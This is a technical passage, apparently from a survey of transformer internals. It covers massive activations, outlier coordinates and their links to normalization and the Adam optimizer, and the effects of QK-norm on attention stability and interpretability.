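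Li associates the difference between the models with Llama's use of RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding, while the other two use LayerNorm. The normalization formula alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If the other coordinates in the earlier example average zero, LayerNorm subtracts only about 0.24 from each coordinate before dividing, so the result is almost the same as RMSNorm's. Position information is a more plausible explanation for GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position and so can distinguish the first token without a spike.

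These findings are compatible because a trained model can rely on a feature that training did not require. Llama 3 8B learned to build its sinks from spikes, so removing the spikes after training destroys the sinks. A model trained without large spikes learns to build its sinks another way.

### Distorted measurements

Spikes distort several measures researchers use to describe a model's internals, including average vector length. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 40 and the first has one of length 3,000, the average is about 70, which describes none of them. Spikes also distort cosine similarity, which was 0.996 for two otherwise unrelated vectors in the earlier example. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between token vectors in language models.

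At a spike token, frozen scales become more accurate for most components, because the spike accounts for nearly all of the divisor and removing an ordinary contribution hardly changes it. But they fail for the MLP that wrote the spike. Removing that MLP would lower the divisor in the example from 15.7 to 1, so the next sublayer would receive every other coordinate at about 16 times the size that the frozen calculation gives. Direct logit attribution has a related problem at the first token of Llama 2 7B, where the fourth and 62nd sublayers would probably both appear to have very large effects, although their contributions nearly cancel.

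The most detailed evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which Delisle and Tan (2026) trained on the middle layers of ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations, so an autoencoder can score well by reproducing little more than that direction. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The variance outside that direction was only about 0.1 percent of the total, so missing a third of it barely lowered the overall figure.

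The dominant direction also distorts estimates of which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then looked for matches to the top 50 in autoencoders trained from other random initializations. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 typically had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. Many features jointly reproduce the dominant direction, and their components in other directions cancel. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation and raises the loss a lot, so the feature looks important even though another training run would divide the reconstruction among features differently.

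Gemma 2 was much less affected. Its dominant direction accounted for 78 percent of the variance in the 2-billion-parameter model and 70 percent in the 9-billion-parameter model, the two lowest figures, and about 90 percent of the top features had a match. Gemma 2 uses Peri-LN, so this result is consistent with the idea that limiting spikes makes a model easier to analyse. However, the evidence comes from only two models by one developer, and they differ from the others in many ways besides normalization.

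Peri-LN doesn't remove the problem from every published tool either. In the autoencoders of *Gemma Scope 2*, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall error. The two were nearly equal for the original *Gemma Scope* (2024), which was made for Gemma 2 and trained without the start-of-text token. In an autoencoder collection for Qwen models, the error outside the dominant direction was about 99 times the overall error, but the two were nearly equal after Delisle and Tan discarded the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths.

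The simplest remedy, leaving out the first token, works in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output, which worked more generally. In the affected models, the proportion of top features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

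## Whether outlier coordinates come from normalization or from the optimizer

The spikes in Llama 2 7B appear in the same few coordinates in every text, and many models also have outlier coordinates that are large at nearly every token. This is puzzling because, once the gains are folded into the weights, nothing in a Pre-LN model with RMSNorm distinguishes one coordinate of the residual stream from another. If a researcher rotates the stream so that every new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and adjusts the weights to match, the model's output stays the same.

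### The rotation symmetry

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that $QQ^\top = I$. With vectors written as rows and the gain folded away, the proof takes three lines:

1. $\lVert xQ\rVert^2 = xQQ^\top x^\top = \lVert x\rVert^2$, so $x$ and $xQ$ have the same root mean square.
2. Therefore $\text{RMSNorm}(xQ) = xQ/\text{RMS}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q$.
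3. Replace each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$, and each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it with $W_{\text{out}}Q$. Each sublayer then computes $\text{RMSNorm}(x)\,QQ^\top W_{\text{in}} = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,W_{\text{in}}$, exactly as before, and the stream becomes $(x+F)Q$ instead of $x+F$.

Multiplying the token vectors by a rotation $Q$ at the start and the unembedding by $Q^\top$ at the end leaves every logit unchanged. One such rotation turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1), so whether a vector has an outlier can depend entirely on the choice of axes.

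*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proved this symmetry and used it to compress models. The method rotates the residual stream so that the least important directions line up with individual coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. This removed up to 25 percent of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 percent of its performance on the test tasks.

Unfolded gains and LayerNorm's mean subtraction both break the symmetry because they depend on the axes. In a Pre-LN model, folding removes both. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the mean subtraction into the token vectors and every $W_{\text{out}}$, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Folding cannot remove Peri-LN's output gains.

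The symmetry applies to what a trained model computes, but training could still favour some axes. A normalization gain that can be folded into other weights after training is still a separate set of learned parameters during training.

### How Elhage, Lasenby and Olah narrowed the search

A model has a privileged basis when its coordinate axes differ systematically from arbitrary directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of such a basis in a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in a test batch of 128 texts.

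That threshold is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis. For one token's vector, with mean $\mu$ over its coordinates,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space follow a bell curve, and so do those of a sum of such directions. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whereas a vector dominated by one coordinate has a kurtosis of about $d$, the number of dimensions. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

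Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes. To test normalization, they replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, so the normalization no longer depended on the axes. The model trained equally well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.

The other possible cause was finite precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sublayers reached the same loss as the baseline.

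In the training experiment, when every sublayer used the same rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the sublayers worked in. When each sublayer had its own rotation, only small traces remained. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and are pronounced only when many sublayers share those axes. The researchers attributed them to Adam, which treats each stored weight separately, but only provisionally, because they had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

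### Adam and the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that rotating the weights also rotates the gradient and every later step. Standard initial weights have no preferred direction either. An SGD-trained model with the rotation symmetry should therefore have a large value concentrated on one axis only by chance.

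Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. On the first step, this ratio is about 1 in size for every weight with a nonzero gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0), but the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), gives (1, 1), which is 41 percent longer. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) showed this effect in attention heads by training two transformers that started as the same function, but with each head's queries and keys rotated in one of them. The two diverged at Adam's first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices differed by 56 percent.

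Singh also points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam. Adam's bias toward the axes is therefore the same for every axis, so something else must determine which ones become outliers.

Later experiments compared Adam with SGD, which Elhage and colleagues had not done. In a small replication, a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had a kurtosis above 100 with Adam and about 3 with SGD, though SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *From Attention to Activation*. Their 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, which used a single gain per normalization, had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 5.0 with SGD and momentum. The SGD model trained eight times longer and reached a slightly lower perplexity, so undertraining does not explain its lack of outliers.

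To get the same effect at Adam's speed, they designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to softmax's denominator so that a head can give almost no attention to anything. The table shows longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model.

| Attention | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
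|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

Changing the optimizer removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but hardly affected the first token, while changing softmax did the reverse. Outlier coordinates and massive activations therefore seem to have partly different causes, although the first token's kurtosis approached normal only with both changes.

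The value of 446 is hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. If OrthoAdam's rotations mix all the coordinates of the residual stream, even a vector with a very large norm should be spread evenly over them. Training must still have depended on the axes to some extent.

Per-coordinate gains are another source of outliers. In a shorter set of runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis was 3.0 with a single gain, 380.9 with ordinary RMSNorm gains, and 188.4 with LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues were right that outliers can arise without these gains, but the gains can apparently produce them when the optimizer does not.

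### Removing normalization

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) studied the role of the architecture. They compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then take the kurtosis of those $d$ numbers without subtracting their mean. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and $d$ when one dominates, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.

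In 130-million-parameter Pre-LN models, kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude during training, whether the normalization was LayerNorm, RMSNorm or RMSNorm without a gain. The version without a gain had the highest kurtosis. With 768 coordinates, kurtosis cannot exceed 768, so the reported rise must refer to the amount above 1. Post-LN models also developed outliers.

They then removed the normalization before each sublayer. Their Outlier Protected block computes $x' = x + \beta F(x)$, where $\beta$ scales as one over the square root of depth to keep the stream from growing too fast. The block also needs something to keep attention from collapsing onto single tokens, and they mainly used QK-norm for this. Some versions also rescale the MLP's internal values. The block therefore still contains some normalization, but the stream enters each sublayer unnormalized.

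At 1.2 billion parameters, the new model and the Pre-LN model both had a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis peaked at around 20 in the new model and above 1,000 in the worst Pre-LN layer. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, kurtosis stayed below 10 in the new model and averaged over 600 across layers in the Pre-LN model.

### Why normalization might matter

He and colleagues relate outliers to the similarity between tokens. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens as rows, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

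$$n^2 d\cdot\text{kurtosis} \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{s,t}\big(XX^\top\big)_{st}^2$$

The right-hand side grows as the tokens' vectors become more alike, so either kurtosis or the second term on the left, the correlations between coordinates, must also grow. In the 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar token vectors, and kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training.

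The equation doesn't determine which of the two terms grows. Suppose two tokens both have the vector (√2, 0). Kurtosis is 2, its maximum for two coordinates, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. After a 45-degree rotation, both vectors are (1, 1), kurtosis is 1, and the correlation term has risen by as much as the kurtosis term has fallen. The right-hand side is 16 in both cases, because rotating the stream doesn't change the similarity between tokens.

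This suggests how the architecture and optimizer could both contribute to outlier coordinates. The architecture influences how similar the tokens become, and an optimizer tied to the axes can turn that similarity into outlier coordinates. He and colleagues found that the relationship between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately.

### Architecture and optimizer together

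Their last change was to use SOAP, which applies Adam's scaling along axes computed from the gradients instead of the axes in which the weights are stored. They tested it on OPT-125m, a small model design from Meta, and converted the trained weights and activations to 8-bit integers. Outliers make this conversion inaccurate. If the values range from −1,000 to 1,000, the 256 levels are about 8 apart, so values near 1 are rounded to zero.

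The four models below were all trained with the same maximum learning rate and without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-LN | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

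Each change removes most of the outliers, and both together remove nearly all. The paper's abstract compares 14.87 with 63.4, the 8-bit perplexity of a Pre-LN model that scored 16.00 before conversion. The table is a fairer comparison, because that baseline used dropout and a lower learning rate, and its 8-bit result had a standard deviation of 50 across three conversions. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between Pre-LN and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately.

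The approach also works in a longer training run. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with a single gain per normalization and Muon, an optimizer that acts on whole weight matrices. The paper reports a kurtosis 0.04 above that of a normal distribution, compared with 1,818.56 above it in standard models. Because the optimizer and the gain changed together, their effects can't be separated in this run.

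In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models based on OLMo 2 with six optimizers and compared the largest value in each vector with the median. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo, which SOAP builds on, had the highest. OLMo 2's output gains may explain part of this, because they scale each coordinate written to the stream separately, whichever optimizer is used. Many runs with Muon and similar optimizers also use Adam for the token embeddings and the unembedding, as Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO*, and both matrices connect directly to the stream.

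Outliers also did not predict how well these models performed after conversion to 4 bits. Among 1.5-billion-parameter models with equal loss before conversion, the one trained with Shampoo scored 63.9 percent after conversion and the one trained with Muon scored 47.8 percent. Errors accumulate across layers, and the largest values don't measure that accumulation.

### How outliers develop during training

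*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026) followed individual coordinates through training in 51-million-parameter models and in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of research models. In three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, no two shared any of their three largest coordinates at the sink token, as one would expect from an optimizer that favours all axes equally. The largest coordinates also settle early. In one version, the final top three were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward.

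The study also explains how Adam could keep these coordinates large. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one coordinate, $\tilde g$ the gradient after Adam's scaling, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Each step subtracts a multiple of $\tilde g + \lambda w$, so the length of $w$ grows while

$$\tilde G = \frac{-\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2} > \lambda$$

For the large coordinates in Pythia, the same ratio with raw gradients was about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, it exceeded 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by the root of its average square, which is small for a small gradient that persistently points the same way, so the division enlarges that gradient. For randomly chosen coordinates, the ratio stayed near zero even after the scaling.

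Weight decay limited activation growth in the paper's experiments, although the title refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". When the researchers removed weight decay near the peak, typical activations kept growing, whereas keeping it at a constant learning rate shrank them by 11 percent. The largest spike peaked at a size roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling weight decay roughly halved it. This agrees with the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, where the largest spike tripled without weight decay.

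After the peak, the spike was concentrated in fewer coordinates. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates held 55 percent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. The measurements don't explain why these three stayed large, because coordinates that later collapsed had similar values of $\tilde G$. All the models were trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), so the study shows how AdamW sustains outliers but not how another optimizer would affect them.

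### How much each explains

The optimizer best explains why large values lie along coordinate axes. Training with SGD nearly eliminated this alignment without any change to the architecture, whereas making the normalization independent of the axes did not. Per-coordinate gains can also create the alignment, so "Adam causes outliers" is too simple as a general rule.

Architecture matters more for whether the stream contains an extreme vector. Under the same optimizer, Peri-LN and gated attention shrank spikes many times over. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) divided the stream into a scratch area and a protected part from which the model reads its answer. The spike at the first token formed again in the protected part, which suggests that it has a function. Even if that function requires a long vector, the vector doesn't have to lie along a coordinate axis.

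The optimizer may also influence vector length. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kaul and colleagues, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam together reduced the largest value at the first token from 56,798 to 182. Even with 4,096 coordinates, a vector with a maximum of 182 can be no longer than about 11,650, so the vector shrank to less than a quarter of its original length, which was at least 56,798. They did not test the two changes separately at this size.

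Avoiding the alignment doesn't seem to reduce capability. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models matched their baseline, and SOAP lowered perplexity in both of He and colleagues' architectures. Adam still benefits from the original axes. Maes and colleagues found that it trained GPT-2 16 percent more slowly when they applied its scaling along random axes. Better-chosen axes can improve training, however. Gong and colleagues adapt the rotation during training and report that their optimizer is 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as AdamW in models that use up to 8 billion parameters per token.

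### When to look at single coordinates

Outlier coordinates are worth looking for in a model trained with Adam because they show which tokens have spikes, what dominates the normalization divisor, and where low-precision arithmetic will fail. In the life-cycle study, the three largest coordinates were the same across ten unrelated texts. A coordinate can also have an identifiable role within one model. For example, coordinate 894 triggers the spike in Llama-3.2-1B. But the same coordinate number has no special meaning in another model, or even in the same model retrained with a different seed.

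Removing coordinates one at a time can understate their importance. At step 16,000 in Pythia-410M, removing any one of the three main coordinates lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. The individual effects are small because each coordinate can partly stand in for the others.

Most of what a model represents probably doesn't align with single coordinates. Adam makes a few coordinates stand out, but that is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to represent a concept. The hidden units of an MLP are different because the non-linearity acts on each one separately, which gives those axes a role in the computation.

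An analyst can check whether a measurement depends on the choice of coordinates by rotating the model and measuring again. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this kind of rotation to remove outliers from trained models before 4-bit conversion, without changing what the models compute. Direct logit attribution, vector lengths and cosine similarities stay the same after the rotation, but a list of the largest coordinates changes.

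The check also shows the limits of a new optimizer as an aid to interpretability. Spreading a spike evenly over 4,096 coordinates would bring kurtosis down to about 3, but the spike token's vector would be just as long and the divisor just as large. The single direction that skewed Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders would still account for the same share of the variance. To fix those problems, a training method has to make the vector shorter or its direction less dominant.

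## QK-norm and what it removes from attention

Unlike the normalizations discussed so far, QK-norm acts on the queries and keys inside attention. Designers add it to prevent a specific training failure, but it also changes what an attention score means.

### How attention logits grow

The attention logit between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key is $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the head width. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) gives the example of logits 760, 752 and 750, which differ by little more than 1 percent, yet softmax gives the first token 99.96 percent of the attention. The head is then hard to retrain because almost no gradient flows back through the softmax. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.0004 here.

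Logits can reach such values because they are products. If training doubles both the query weights and the key weights, the logits quadruple. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write out the effect of one training step on the matrix of logits $L$:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^\top + (\Delta Q)\,K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A given change in the keys moves the logits more when the queries have larger norms, and vice versa. As these norms grow during training, later steps at a fixed learning rate therefore change the logits more.

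*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in an 8-billion-parameter image model. The loss fell at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. Attention logits had passed 50,000, and heads put nearly all their attention on single tokens. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the divergence, and the team used this method in its 22-billion-parameter model.

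In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. The logits also grew when the researchers replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, so saturation results from the growth rather than causing it.

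In one scaling study, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. The researchers predicted from the trend in smaller models that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did. They also forced the largest attention logit in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss worsened at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or MLP sublayers. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

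### From translation to Qwen3

Henry and colleagues introduced QK-norm for translation between languages with little training data. Their version scales every query and key to length one, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, a head that applied softmax to cosines alone could give one token out of 100 at most about 7 percent of its attention. They therefore multiply the cosine by a learned number, which started between 12 and 13 in their experiments.

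The average gain over five language pairs was 0.928 BLEU. Nearly half of it came from Galician to English, the smallest dataset. The new model also used a different normalization elsewhere, so QK-norm may not account for the whole gain.

Current models normalize queries and keys using RMSNorm with learned gains, instead of scaling them to unit length and using a single multiplier. Qwen3 adds QK-norm to stabilize training (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the published code of several open models and found that QK-norm accounts for two added lines and two changed lines between Llama's attention code and Qwen3's. Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also use QK-norm. *ViT-5* (2026) makes it a default for vision transformers because it sharply reduced loss spikes, though it improved accuracy only modestly.

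### The bound on a logit

The logit factors into two lengths and an angle:

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\,\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

RMSNorm with gains of 1 sets the query and key lengths to $\sqrt{d_h}$, so the logit is $\sqrt{d_h}\cos\theta_{ij}$. With a head width of 128, every logit lies between $-\sqrt{128}$ and $\sqrt{128}$, or about ±11.3. This still allows sharp attention. If one key matches the query exactly and 4,096 others are perpendicular to the query, the matching key receives 95 percent of the attention. If its cosine with the query is only 0.5, it receives about 7 percent.

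Learned gains can raise the bound on attention logits to $\sqrt{d_h}$ times the largest query gain times the largest key gain. With a head width of 128, gains of 3 on both sides would allow a logit of 102. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) started the gains at 2 in small models with a head width of 64, which raised the initial bound from 8 to 32. Training then lowered the gains. QK-norm therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on logits, but all tokens share the same gains, so the model cannot scale up a single token's key to give that token more attention.

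QK-norm also weakens the feedback between queries and keys. *HybridNorm* (2025) derives the gradients and shows that QK-norm makes the query and key weights depend less on the other attention weights.

### One divisor per head or one per layer

Qwen3 normalizes each head's query and key separately. OLMo 3 joins the queries of all the heads in a layer into one vector and divides it by a single number, then does the same for the keys. This limits the combined vector's total length but not how that length is distributed among the heads.

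The difference can be large. OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model has 32 heads of width 128, so with gains of 1, the joined query and key vectors each have length 64. If every head's part is equally long, each part has length 11.3 and the usual bound applies. If all of the length were in one head, for both the query and the key, that head's logits could reach $64\cdot 64/\sqrt{128}$, or about 362.

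The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a similar problem in models based on OLMo 3 and trained with the Muon optimizer. A few heads developed unusually long queries and keys, their logits kept growing, and the gradient spiked. An ordinary OLMo 3 design trained with Muon had the same problem. Switching to per-head QK-norm, with all other settings unchanged, kept the logits bounded.

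The team thinks the instability arises because Muon updates whole weight matrices, which couples the updates of different heads, while the layer-wide divisor controls only their combined size. Their experiment supports per-head normalization more directly than it supports this explanation. They still kept the layer-wide version in their main run, for comparability with OLMo 3, and completed 5.73 trillion tokens of training, so the instability does not always make training fail. Wortsman and colleagues had already found that per-head normalization works better with AdamW.

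### Sharpness and pull

QK-norm fixes the lengths of queries and keys, which affect attention in different ways. Take a query whose logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, which gives them about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the attention. Doubling the query's length doubles every logit and changes the shares to 87, 12 and 2 percent. Doubling the second key's length instead raises only that token's logit, and the shares become 47, 47 and 6 percent. A longer query therefore concentrates its token's attention on fewer tokens, while a longer key increases the attention its token gets from queries that point towards it. Under per-head QK-norm, neither change in length would have any effect.

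In *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models use the lengths of their key and query vectors. They ran 190-million-parameter models on 128 passages of web text and replaced each key's length with that of a key at the same position in another passage, keeping its direction unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK-norm. Shuffling query lengths raised the loss by only 0.017 with standard attention.

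The 0.188 shows that a standard model relies on key length. The 0.00012 was nearly guaranteed, because QK-norm had already made the key lengths almost equal, so the shuffle swapped nearly identical numbers.

This QK-norm model still had some token-specific strength. It used the layer-wide version, and the shuffle applied to the joined vector of all 12 heads. When Tao and colleagues shuffled lengths within each head, the loss rose by 0.628 under QK-norm and 0.769 in standard attention. A token could no longer have a longer key overall, but it could still have a long key in one head and a short one in another. Per-head QK-norm should remove this variation too, though they did not test it.

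A trained model can also rely on length without having needed it. At the same size, the QK-norm model had a lower validation loss than the standard one, 4.10 against 4.19. Results from small vision models are less favourable to QK-norm. In *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), a small image classifier reached 72.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet with standard attention and 71.6 to 72.5 percent with three versions of QK-norm. Normalizing only the keys, which let each token still control the sharpness of its own attention, gave 73.4 percent.

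### QK-MAP

Tao and colleagues propose to control the size of queries and keys while keeping information about magnitude. Their method, QK-MAP, first passes the attention input $x$ through sines and cosines:

$$\Phi(x) = \big[\cos(xW_p+b_p),\ \sin(xW_p+b_p)\big], \qquad q=\Phi(x)W_Q, \qquad k=\Phi(x)W_K$$

Here $W_p$ and $b_p$ are learned. Because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ for each pair, $\Phi(x)$ has the same length for every input. Making $x$ longer changes the angles, and therefore the coordinates, but not the length of $\Phi(x)$. The values are computed from $x$ as usual. The version in the table below also adds a learned multiple of $x$ to $\Phi(x)$ and has slightly narrower MLPs to keep the parameter count equal.

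| Parameters | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370M | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760M | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1B | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7B | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

*Validation loss in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.*

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at all five sizes, which would be unlikely if the method made no difference. But its lead over standard attention shrank from 0.21 to 0.03, and the 7-billion-parameter models trained on only 20 billion tokens with one random seed. The 0.01 difference between QK-norm and standard attention at that size is too small to interpret.

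The results don't establish that QK-MAP helps by preserving magnitude. These models apply an RMSNorm before attention, which removes the length of the residual stream from $x$. Standard keys differ in length mainly because $W_K$ stretches some directions more than others. QK-MAP also adds a non-linear step to the computation of queries and keys, and this alone might lower the loss. Tao and colleagues compared several ways of attaching the sines and cosines but didn't test a different non-linear function of the same size. A simpler version of QK-MAP lost 0.194 in the shuffle experiment, so it does use key length, but they note that the test doesn't show which part of the method produces the variation.

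The results also do not show that QK-MAP can replace QK-norm as a safeguard. Its bound on the logits is proportional to the size of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which can grow during training. Standard attention with a normalized input has the same kind of bound, and its logits can still explode. The experiments did not test whether QK-MAP prevents this, because they used peak learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.0006, at which standard attention also trained successfully.

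### Reading a head from its weights

To explain why a head attends where it does, an analyst would like to read the rule from the weights. Standard attention allows this. Let $r_i$ be the residual stream of token $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its root mean square, and fold the input gain into the weights. Leaving positions aside, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i\,\big(W_QW_K^\top\big)\,r_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

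The matrix in the middle is fixed, and the numerator is bilinear, meaning linear in each token's stream separately. An analyst can therefore split both streams into the outputs of earlier components and get one term for each pair of outputs. A large term might show that a head attends to tokens that a particular earlier head has written to. Rotary position encoding replaces the matrix with one fixed matrix for each distance between tokens.

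QK-norm puts two more input-dependent denominators into the calculation, the root mean squares of the query and the key. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, work out the algebra for a different purpose, saving memory when a model generates text. The gains fold into fixed weights, and one number per query and one per key remain. With $G$ for the diagonal matrix of the combined gains,

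$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i\,\big(W_Q\,G\,W_K^\top\big)\,r_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\text{RMS}(r_iW_Q)\;\text{RMS}(r_jW_K)}$$

The old divisors $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ no longer appear in the attention score. Dividing the stream by $\sigma_i$ also divides the query by $\sigma_i$, and QK-norm then cancels the change. This works when the input normalization is RMSNorm and the queries and keys have no biases, as in Qwen3. However, the new divisors differ between heads. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer that share 8 sets of keys, so an analyst needs 40 divisors per token to reproduce a layer's scores, instead of the one needed without QK-norm.

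If we freeze these divisors, we predict the effect of removing a component less accurately than we would in standard attention. Suppose a query has two perpendicular parts, with lengths 3 and 4, and the key points along the first part. The query's length is 5, so the cosine is 0.6. Removing the part of length 4 raises the cosine to 1, although that part contributed nothing to the dot product. With the divisor frozen, we would predict no change. In standard attention, the removal would affect the score only through $\sigma_i$, which depends on the whole residual stream and usually changes little.

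QK-norm also makes the weights alone less informative. Under per-head QK-norm, multiplying a head's query weights by ten has no effect on its output, so large entries in $W_QW_K^\top$ no longer indicate strong attention. QK-MAP would be even harder to interpret because its scores are bilinear in sines and cosines of the stream, so the contributions of earlier components do not simply add.

Removing token-specific length makes recorded scores easier to interpret. In standard attention, a high score can come from a close match or just from a long key. With per-head QK-norm and roughly equal gains, the score is approximately the cosine between query and key times a known constant. An analyst can therefore compare scores across tokens and texts, and the key with the highest cosine gets the most attention.

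QK-norm's help is limited because a model can recreate both effects through the directions of its queries and keys. If all of a head's queries share a common component, a key that points along it attracts all of them. A query can make its own attention more even by pointing partly in a direction that no key uses, which lowers all its cosines. Attention sinks still occur with QK-norm, including in the 7-billion-parameter model that combined it with output normalization. In Tao and colleagues' largest models, the first token of 512-token texts received 4.2 percent of the attention with QK-norm and 3.9 percent without it. A high cosine therefore means that a query and a key point in similar directions, but the token's content may still be irrelevant.

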